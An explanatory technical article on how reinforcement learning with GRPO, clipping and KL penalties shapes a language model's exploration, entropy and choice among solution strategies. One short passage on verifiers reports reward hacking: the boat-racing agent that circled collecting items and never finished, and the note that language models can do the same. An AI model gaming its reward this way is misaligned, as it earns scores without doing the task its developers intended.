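# Exploration and reward in the reinforcement learning of language models: how a model settles on a strategy

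## How a language model samples answers and learns from their scores

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace the large-scale use of this method to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used it to fit a model to human preferences. They credit DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with showing that it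 can substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

During this stage, the model learns from its own scored answers, so it doesn't need to be shown a correct one. Because scoring can only select among answers the model has written, what it learns depends heavily on which answers it already tends to write and how randomly it samples them.

The policy is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning begins. A rollout is one complete answer that the model writes during training. A strategy is a recognisable way of doing the task, which many differently worded rollouts can share.

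### From logits to a sampled token

To write a token, the model computes one number, a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, typically somewhere between 32,000 and 150,000 entries. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. A setting called the temperature, τ, divides the logits beforehand. The probability of token v, with logit z_v, is

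$$\pi(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, and the answer can begin with only three tokens, "Factor", "Use" and "Try", with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Opening token | Logit | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Use | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Try | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

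The model then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature sharpens the distribution (as τ approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token), and a high one flattens it. Temperature therefore affects which answers the model trains on. If the model samples eight separate answers, the chance that none opens with "Try" is 88% at temperature 0.5, 47% at temperature 1 and 19% at temperature 2.

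The model appends the chosen token to the text and computes fresh logits from the longer text. Everything written so far therefore shapes what comes next. After "Factor", the continuation "the quadratic as (x − 2)(x − 3)" is very likely, and a table of trial values is not. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

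$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and y_{<t} for the tokens before position t. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about one in 38,000, so the model will rarely write exactly that answer twice.

A strategy's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that carry it out, so it is much higher than that of any single answer. Suppose that 98% of the answers that open with "Factor" solve the equation by factoring, as do 10% of those that open with "Use" ("Use the fact that 2 and 3 multiply to 6..."), while the rest use the quadratic formula. At temperature 1, the factoring strategy then has a probability of 0.665 × 0.98 + 0.245 × 0.10, or about 0.68. The opening token alone determines most of this probability.

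### Where the variety comes from

At each position, a language model normally computes one probability distribution over possible next tokens, draws one token from it and moves on. It does not usually try "Factor" and "Use" in turn and keep the better one, the way a chess engine compares moves. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the classical terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. As Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness in the process comes from the policy's token distribution rather than from the environment.

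A reasoning model can change methods in the middle of an answer by writing, for example, "that fails, let me use the formula instead." The training algorithm usually scores those words together with the rest of the rollout, and the tendency to write them is another habit the model brings to training.

Variety therefore comes from drawing many whole rollouts for the same prompt. The training update compares them afterwards, and the model that generated them plays no part in the comparison. Yang and colleagues describe three methods that build branching into training (TreeRL, TreePO and BFS-PO). These split a rollout at positions where the model's predictions are uncertain and follow several continuations from there, but Yang and colleagues consider search inside the training loop a largely open area.

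### Reward models and verifiers

The score, or reward, usually comes from one of two sources. In training from human feedback, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a separate model, the reward model, to predict such choices. In the usual set-up, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. The reward model can score any text, but its scores may mean little for text quite unlike its training data.

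A verifier is a program that scores a rollout by a fixed rule. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, say, or runs a piece of code against tests. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The typical verifier gives 1 for full success and 0 for everything else, which makes the reward sparse; a graded reward also gives partial credit, for instance for the share of tests that a program passes. (Some developers instead prompt a language model to act as the judge, which puts a learned component back in.)

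A verifier doesn't reward an answer for being pleasing, but it too measures only a proxy for what its designers want. A model can reach the correct final number through bad reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing game that rewarded collecting items as well as winning. The trained agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. Earning reward without accomplishing the intended task is called reward hacking, and a language model can do it with either kind of scorer.

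### One score for every token

Training tries to raise the average reward over the prompts in a dataset D and over the answers that the policy gives to them:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The difficulty is that r may come from a program that returns 0 or 1, and no one can differentiate a program's verdict with respect to the model's weights. Nor does anyone need to. For a single prompt, J is the sum over all possible answers of π_θ(y|x) · r(x,y), and the weights appear only in the first factor. The derivative of a probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, back into an average over answers, and sampling can estimate an average:

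$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the policy gradient, which Lambert derives step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The sum over tokens appears because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Each term is the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes one token more likely at its position. The reward is outside the sum because it scores the whole answer, so it multiplies every term equally.

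When a single score applies to the whole answer, a correct rollout that contains a slip ("2 and 4... no, 2 and 3") has the slip reinforced too. But slips appear more often in rollouts that fail, so over enough samples training makes them less likely. For tokens that don't affect the result, the increases and decreases in probability cancel out on average. The individual updates are noisy, especially for long answers, where one score applies to thousands of tokens. There are finer scoring methods, including reward models that rate each step of the reasoning, but a single score for the whole answer remains the common practice in RLVR.

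Noise is also why training doesn't use the raw reward. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the formula above makes correct answers more likely but has no direct effect on wrong ones. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, lets wrong answers contribute too. Lambert shows that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if it doesn't depend on the sampled answer. Such a baseline can also reduce the noise considerably. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the rollout scored than the average it is compared with. Training makes the rollout's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

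### Comparing a group of rollouts

The average has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network, the critic, to predict at each token how much reward will follow. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, objected that the critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that it is hard to train for every token when only the last one receives a score. The paper's replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the critic. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's own run), scores them all, and measures each against the group:

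$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

All tokens of rollout i receive the advantage A_i. GRPO and its variants have since become the default for language models. Yang and colleagues say this is because a language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly without resetting an external environment, so extra samples can replace the critic and save the memory it would need.

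Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for the quadratic equation and two of them are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The correct rollouts lie 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, which is 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two sides balance, since two pushes of 1.73 equal six of 0.58. (This uses the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it, dividing by the group size. Dividing by seven instead would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

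The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives a sense of where the learning happens:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Same, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

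Dividing by the standard deviation gives a large weight to a lone success on a hard problem, which seems desirable because that success may be the only evidence that the problem is solvable. The division gives just as much weight to a lone failure on an easy problem, so a variant called Dr. GRPO omits it. Lambert treats the choice as a trade-off, because the variant also gives less weight to hard problems on which only a few rollouts succeed.

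The top and bottom rows matter most for exploration. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the comparison contributes nothing to the update. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens with prompts that are too easy or too hard, and also with policies whose rollouts have become too alike. The training set-up in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) stores only samples with nonzero advantage and waits until it has a full batch of them before it updates the weights. This avoids diluted updates, but it cannot supply a correct answer to a group that has none. Clay and colleagues stress that, under a sparse reward, training cannot reinforce a behaviour the model never samples.

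The group comparison also does not distinguish between strategies. If one of the two correct rollouts factors the equation and the other uses the formula, both receive +1.73. The strategy the model samples more often is therefore reinforced more often, and it can replace another that works equally well.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

After an update, the algorithm normally discards its rollouts and samples new ones from the updated model. This makes the training on-policy, meaning that the model learns from rollouts produced by its current version. In practice, training is only approximately on-policy. Large training systems sample and update in parallel, so some rollouts come from slightly older weights, and many implementations take several gradient steps on one batch before replacing it.

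Clipping, which GRPO inherited from PPO, limits how far those repeated steps can go. For each token the algorithm tracks the ratio ρ between the token's probability now and its probability when the model sampled it, and it maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where the clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving a push once its probability has grown by more than 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has shrunk by more than 20%. A token that has moved the wrong way still gets its full correction. On the first step after sampling, ρ is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* reports only one update per round of sampling, so the device should have been idle there.

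The clipping limit is proportional to a token's starting probability, so rare tokens have less room to rise. A token at probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before clipping applies, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Lambert warns that this can keep a model from learning rare but important reasoning steps.

The KL penalty works over the whole of training. It charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning. The charge is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

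$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model finds unlikely. In the three-token example at temperature 1, a policy that becomes certain to open with "Factor" pays log(1/0.665), or 0.41. One that becomes certain to open with "Try" pays 2.41. The penalty is there to keep the text fluent and to make it harder for the policy to drift into reward hacking, but it also makes rare habits expensive to adopt.

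*DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Another chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as the most popular restraint in training from human feedback as of 2026. It has become less common in training with verifiable rewards, where many set-ups omit it. Two experiments described as "GRPO" may therefore behave quite differently if only one uses the penalty.

### Measuring variety

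Token entropy puts a number on how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At one position it is

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

and researchers average it over the positions in a rollout. The three opening tokens at temperature 1 have an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 if all three were equally likely. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 0.11, and the model opens nearly every answer the same way. A fall of the average to near zero during training goes by the name of entropy collapse.

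Average entropy takes little compute to measure, and nearly every experiment in this field can report it, but it reflects variety in wording, which may not mean variety in strategy. A model can keep its entropy high by phrasing the factoring argument in a hundred ways and never use the formula. Yang and colleagues likewise criticize most exploration methods for encouraging different tokens rather than different approaches. Averaging also hides differences between tokens, since entropy tends to be higher where the model plans or changes direction than where it carries out a calculation.

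The other common measure, pass@k, looks at results. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and for a benchmark researchers average this over the problems. With p = 0.25, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@8 is 0.90.

Comparing pass@k at small and large k can show differences between models that accuracy alone does not. A model that always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half scores 0.50 at both pass@1 and pass@8. A model that solves each problem on 40% of its tries scores only 0.40 at pass@1 but 0.98 at pass@8.

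## A small model of competing strategies

A model with only a few numbers gives an idea of how strongly GRPO favours the strategy the policy already samples most, and whether this can hold back a strategy that works better.

In this model, each strategy is a single option with its own logit z_i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_i. For each rollout, the policy samples a strategy from these probabilities, and strategy i earns a reward of 1 with probability q_i and 0 otherwise. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines that pay out at different rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) apply it to RLVR in *Rate or Fate?*, on the grounds that a model's many answers to one prompt typically fall into a few recurring solution paths.

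Unlike the bandit, a language model has no single logit for "factoring", and the weights that produce the strategy also affect its responses to other prompts, so success on one problem can shift the strategy used on another. The bandit is useful for understanding the direction and relative size of the changes, but its step counts don't carry over to real training runs.

### How far each logit moves

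Suppose the policy samples strategy c and the rollout earns a reward r. Its advantage is A = r − J, where J = Σ p_j q_j is the average success rate. The policy gradient moves each logit by the advantage times the derivative of log p_c with respect to that logit. For a softmax, the derivative is 1 − p_c for the sampled strategy's own logit and −p_i for any other. At a learning rate of 1, this gives

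$$\Delta z_c=(1-p_c)A,\qquad \Delta z_i=-p_iA\quad(i\neq c)$$

A success raises the chosen option's logit and lowers all the others, and the changes add up to zero. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that the factor 1 − p_c gives a rarely chosen option a larger boost when the policy chooses it.

That boost comes seldom, however, and the average over many rollouts looks quite different. Every rollout moves z_i by −p_i A, whichever strategy it used, and a rollout of strategy i adds a further A. Since the average advantage over all rollouts is zero, the first part cancels out, leaving

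$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_i]=p_i\,(q_i-J)$$

The same formula appears in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). The term in brackets is the strategy's margin over the current average. It is multiplied by p_i because the policy learns about a strategy only by using it.

Suppose a puzzle has three strategies: a familiar method that works 60% of the time, a careful method that works 90% of the time, and guessing, which never works. The base model guesses on 65% of attempts, uses the familiar method on 30%, and uses the careful method on 5%. Its average success rate is 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.225.

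| Strategy | Probability p | Success rate q | q − J | Expected logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.30 | 0.6 | +0.375 | +0.1125 |
| Careful | 0.05 | 0.9 | +0.675 | +0.034 |
| Guessing | 0.65 | 0 | −0.225 | −0.146 |

The careful method beats the average by far more than the familiar method does, but its logit rises less than a third as much because the policy uses it a sixth as often. One step increases the odds of the familiar method over the careful one from 6:1 to about 6.5:1, even though the familiar method is worse.

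### How the better strategy catches up

Repeating the step, with fresh values of p and J each time, gives the following course:

| Step | Familiar | Careful | Guessing | J | Familiar : careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 0.225 | 6:1 |
| 10 | 77.9% | 6.3% | 15.7% | 0.525 | 12:1 |
| 21 | 87.5% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 0.580 | 14:1 |
| 37 | 88.8% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 0.600 | 12:1 |

For about the first twenty steps, nearly all the improvement comes from replacing guesses with the familiar method. The careful method's logit rises at every step, but its probability falls from 6.6% at step 6 to 6.0% at step 18 because the familiar method's logit rises faster.

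As J approaches 0.6, the familiar method's margin over the average shrinks to zero, while the careful method still has a margin of 0.3. The odds begin to shift toward the careful method at about step 21. Once J passes 0.6, the familiar method is below average and its logit begins to fall. The careful method overtakes it around step 75.

In this model, then, the better strategy wins if training goes on long enough and the updates follow their averages, but neither condition can be safely assumed. A developer who stopped at step 30, when the success rate was nearly flat at 0.59, would have a policy that uses the worse method about 89% of the time. The careful method also takes longer to catch up when its share is smaller, roughly in inverse proportion. If its share were 0.1% and the familiar method had the rest, it would need about 1,700 steps to catch up, and at that share it would appear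 in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight rollouts.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change this path much. In large groups it multiplies all three logit changes by the same number, so the policy passes through the same states at a different speed. Clipping also matters little here. Rad and colleagues calculate that it has no first-order effect on the average change when steps are small.

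### Equally good strategies

With a verifier that checks only the final answer, two strategies may well both be reliable. Let every correct strategy have a success rate of 1 and every other strategy a rate of 0. The formula then moves the difference between two correct strategies' logits by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(z_1-z_2)]=(p_1-p_2)(1-J)$$

When two correct strategies compete, training increases the lead of the more common one, even though it is no better. Among wrong strategies, training instead reduces the most common one the most. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, errors therefore become evenly spread across the wrong strategies over time, while correct answers concentrate on whichever correct strategy had the highest probability at the start.

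Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace this narrowing to two causes. One is the objective. The average reward is the total probability on correct answers, regardless of how the policy divides that total among them. A policy that always factors, one that factors half the time and uses the formula otherwise, and any other mixture of correct strategies all score 1. They call the objective indifferent among these policies. Maximising it therefore doesn't determine how the policy divides its probability, which depends instead on the path that training takes.

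The other cause is a self-reinforcing cycle in sampling. With K rollouts per prompt (the group size), a strategy of probability p appears K·p times on average. Each appearance of a correct strategy adds the same positive advantage, so the more common strategy is reinforced more in total. Its probability rises, and it appears more often in the next group. Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change in the log of the ratio between two correct strategies' probabilities as η · A⁺ · K · (p₁ − p₂), where η is the learning rate and A⁺ is the advantage of a correct rollout. The change is proportional to the gap between the probabilities, so the gap widens faster as it grows.

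The last stage of the cycle begins when a strategy becomes much rarer than 1/K. As with pass@k, the chance that a group contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^K:

| Probability of the strategy | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 66% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |

When Lochab and colleagues trained language models, they used eight rollouts per prompt. At that group size, a strategy with a probability of 1% is missing from about 92% of groups. They conclude that the collapse is irreversible because a strategy below the threshold gets practically no learning signal.

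"Irreversible" is somewhat too strong, because a strategy at 1% is still sampled occasionally, and a single success in a group of failures would give it a large advantage. In the proof, an unsampled strategy also always loses probability as the sampled ones gain, but whether this happens depends on what else is in the group. In the puzzle above, suppose a group of eight contains three successes with the familiar method and five failed guesses. Guessing loses so much probability that the careful method rises from 5.0% to 5.3% without being sampled. Its probability still falls relative to the familiar method's, and once most wrong answers are gone, it falls in absolute terms too.

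### Three correct outputs out of twenty

To watch the cycle directly, Lochab and colleagues built a toy version in which they could read every probability. The policy is a softmax over 20 tokens, and the verifier accepts three of them. At each step, the policy samples K tokens, and GRPO updates the logits using a reward of 1 for each accepted token and 0 for any other. They ran 300 steps from each of three starting points, with five random seeds per starting point, and measured how the policy divided its correct answers among the three accepted tokens.

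When the three correct tokens started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most probable one won in all five runs, and the final entropy over the three was about 16% of its maximum. With a mild head start (41%, 32% and 27%), the most probable token again won all five runs, but more slowly, and the entropy ended at 32% of the maximum. A split of 91%, 6% and 3% has about that entropy, so even with a mild head start the model had mostly settled on one token. The total probability on correct tokens stayed high, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

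The third starting point gave all three tokens the same probability. The expected change in their ratios is then zero, so a policy that followed the expected change exactly would keep them equal. All five runs still collapsed to a single, arbitrary token. One token won three runs, and the other two won one each. A finite group almost never contains equal numbers of the three tokens, so chance puts one slightly ahead, and the cycle then widens the lead until one token takes over.

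### Systematic drift or sampling noise

The proof that ratios keep diverging treats the advantage A⁺ as a constant, but in GRPO it varies with the success rate J. In a large group, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of (1 − J)/J, which is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. The push that separates the correct strategies therefore disappears as errors do, and the claim that the drift accelerates holds only while failures are still common.

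In a small calculation, two correct strategies start with probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a wrong one starts with 40%. The calculation uses the average updates, without dividing by the standard deviation. After about 60 steps, the error rate has fallen to 1% and the ratio between the two correct strategies has risen from 2:1 to about 8:1. Reaching 23:1 takes roughly another 500 steps. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, the most common correct strategy still approaches 100% probability, but at a pace that slows towards zero. A training run that quickly reaches a low error rate may end with that strategy well short of 100%.

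A more basic objection concerns the factor p_i. It comes from taking the ordinary gradient with respect to softmax logits, and a different way of measuring step size removes it. The natural gradient rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities, rather than how much it changes the logits. As *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* sets out, the logits then simply move in proportion to the rewards, and the probabilities follow

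$$\dot p_i=p_i\,(q_i-J)$$

where the dot stands for the rate of change over training. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type spreads according to its fitness relative to the population average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had earlier derived a matching update for policies that a neural network computes.

The formula is almost the same as before, but it now describes the probabilities instead of the logits. As a result, the ratio between two strategies' probabilities changes, on average, only if their rewards differ. In the puzzle, the careful method gains on the familiar one from the first step and catches up after about 6 units of training time.

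Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model GRPO in this second way. They also predict a collapse, but attribute it to noise. Nothing holds the ratios in place, so random variation in sampling accumulates until one strategy displaces the rest. Biologists call this process genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a small population even if it gives no advantage. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a policy with twelve possible answers, eight of them correct and divided among three strategies. At a batch size of 16, the median run settled on one dominant answer after about 4,700 steps. At a batch size of 64, no run had done so by step 5,000. The slower collapse fits their explanation, since larger samples are less noisy.

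The toy experiment by Lochab and colleagues allows a rough test between the two accounts. If noise alone were at work, a correct token's expected share would never change, so its chance of ending up as the sole survivor would equal its starting share. A token that started at 41% would then have about a 1% chance of winning all five runs. It did win all five, so in that experiment there was a systematic drift towards the more common answer as well as noise.

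But the experiment cannot settle which account fits a language model better, because it uses an ordinary gradient on a table of separate logits, which is the assumption in dispute. In a network, the strategies' logits come from shared weights, and an update to those weights need not reproduce either formula. Both accounts do support the weaker conclusion that a reward for correctness alone does nothing to preserve a rare correct strategy. The effect of noise is also limited, because a group with only correct rollouts produces no update.

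Switching to natural-gradient-style updates would not clearly help either. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) examines update rules that raise a sampled option's logit by a roughly fixed amount each time. Under these rules, a streak of early samples can commit the policy to an inferior option before it has properly tried the better one. The ordinary softmax gradient commits more slowly. Theoretical results for bandits also may not carry over to RLVR. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), for example, assumes that no two options have the same average reward, but correct strategies in RLVR often do.

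### What a KL penalty does to the odds

All of this leaves out the KL penalty, which Lochab and colleagues set to zero. With the penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, and the objective is no longer indifferent. For a given prompt there is exactly one best policy. Finding it takes a few lines, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each answer y, add a constant λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, and set the result to zero:

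$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by an exponential of its reward. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), this form of distribution is much older than language models. In physics it is called the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists had derived it for problems with a KL cost by 2007.

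For two options a and b, the normalising constant cancels, and the odds between them are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

We can apply this to the careful and familiar methods by using each method's success rate as its reward, which makes the reward gap 0.3. We assume the reference model is nine times as likely to use the familiar method as the careful one.

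| β | Factor on the odds | Resulting odds for the careful method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 6.7:1 against |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3:1 against |
| 0.137 | 9 | even |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.2:1 in favour |
| 0.04 | 1,808 | 201:1 in favour |

The preference flips where β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log probability, here 0.3/log 9. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition and checks it on a small simulated policy with two good regions, with rewards of 0.75 and 1. The formula predicts a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy changed its preference between 0.15 and 0.10.

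They also use the odds formula to argue that narrowing is often the correct solution to the problem as developers pose it. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that start out equally likely makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at the optimum. A model that reaches this optimum will almost never give the lower-reward answer, however well the algorithm explores.

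If the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 at every β, so if the reference model favours one correct strategy by 9:1, the optimum does too. The penalty therefore counteracts the drift described above by pulling the ratio back towards its starting value, but it never makes the rarer strategy more competitive than it was in the reference model. Lowering β doesn't help the rarer strategy either, because it only weakens this pull.

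The table holds each method's success rate fixed, so training can change only how often the policy chooses each method. But the formula applies to whole answers, and a policy that could also favor correct answers within each method would reach a different optimum. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that optimum puts nearly all the probability on correct answers. The careful method then gains only because a larger share of its original answers were correct, 0.9 against 0.6. This multiplies its odds by 1.5 instead of 20, and the familiar method stays ahead by 6:1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) equates the KL divergence between whole answers with the divergence between strategies, which in general requires that the mix of answers within each strategy not change.

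A real network may not be able to reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the ideal mixture of correct answers, so training can only reach the closest policy available. As β shrinks, any difference in success rate between the available policies eventually outweighs differences in how close they are to the base model. A policy that gives one reliable answer can then beat a more varied one that makes slightly more mistakes. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction. If it is right, a weak KL penalty could lead to collapse even where the exact optimum would preserve the base model's whole range of correct answers.

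## Eleven models that lose their randomness

When developers reward a language model only for correctness, it loses variety much as the policy in the bandit model did, and most of the loss comes early in training. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shaped how later studies approached this problem.

The experiments started with eleven base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and trained them on mathematics and coding problems that a verifier could score. Training sampled eight rollouts per prompt, skipped prompts where all eight succeeded or all eight failed, and used no KL penalty. GRPO was the main algorithm, with three others for comparison.

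In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and then sank towards zero. Accuracy on separate test problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

### A formula linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that a formula with only two constants describes each of these runs closely. If H is the token entropy on the training prompts and R is the accuracy on the test problems, then

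$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Accuracy, given by b − a·e^H, rises as the entropy H falls and reaches its maximum of b − a when entropy is zero. With made-up constants of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a model scores 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 44% at 0.25 and 50% at zero. On this reading, training uses up randomness to gain accuracy, so the gains end when no randomness remains.

The constants depend on the model and its training data. The algorithm seems not to matter, since GRPO and two alternatives gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants change smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so a developer could in principle estimate a large model's ceiling from smaller models before training it.

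Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, about 15% of the total, and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. This is less impressive than it appears, because the formula converts entropy into accuracy but doesn't predict how entropy will change. Also, if these runs followed the average course, more than three-quarters of the gain came before the predicted steps.

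The fit also doesn't show that losing entropy stops the improvement. Any two quantities that change quickly and then flatten out will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. A model that had learned all it could from its training problems would also become more certain and stop improving.

Cui and colleagues doubt how general the law is, because entropy behaved differently in studies that used other starting models or rollouts from a different model. They also say that the ceiling applies only if entropy runs out. They attribute the ceiling to the narrow distributions that pretrained models start with, rather than to a basic limit of reinforcement learning.

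One way to test the causal reading is to keep entropy from falling. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, using a bonus that applied whenever entropy dropped below its starting value of 0.37. Final entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.018 under plain GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, so a model can improve a great deal without losing much of its randomness. But plain GRPO reached 45.0%, only 0.4 percentage points lower, with about one-seventeenth of the final entropy, which suggests that something other than entropy was limiting this model.

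### Which updates lower entropy

The cause of the fall is easiest to see at a single position in an answer. Suppose an update changes the logit of each possible token i by Δz_i. To a first approximation, the softmax function then changes the token's probability by

$$\delta p_i=p_i\left(\Delta z_i-\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\right)$$

so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. The derivative of the entropy with respect to p_i is −(1 + log p_i). The 1 drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero, which leaves

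$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\left(\Delta z_i-\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\right)=-\text{Cov}\left(\log p,\,\Delta z\right)$$

The covariance, weighted by token probability, measures whether tokens that are already likely get larger logit increases. If they do, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

If only token k's logit changes, by ε, the covariance simplifies to ε · p_k · (log p_k + H). For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.802. Raising the top token's logit by 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.5 × 0.7 × (−0.357 + 0.802), or 0.156.

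| Logit raised by 0.5 | New probabilities | Predicted entropy change | Actual entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token at 0.7 | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | −0.156 | −0.161 |
| Token at 0.2 | 0.62, 0.29, 0.09 | +0.081 | +0.069 |
| Token at 0.1 | 0.66, 0.19, 0.15 | +0.075 | +0.077 |

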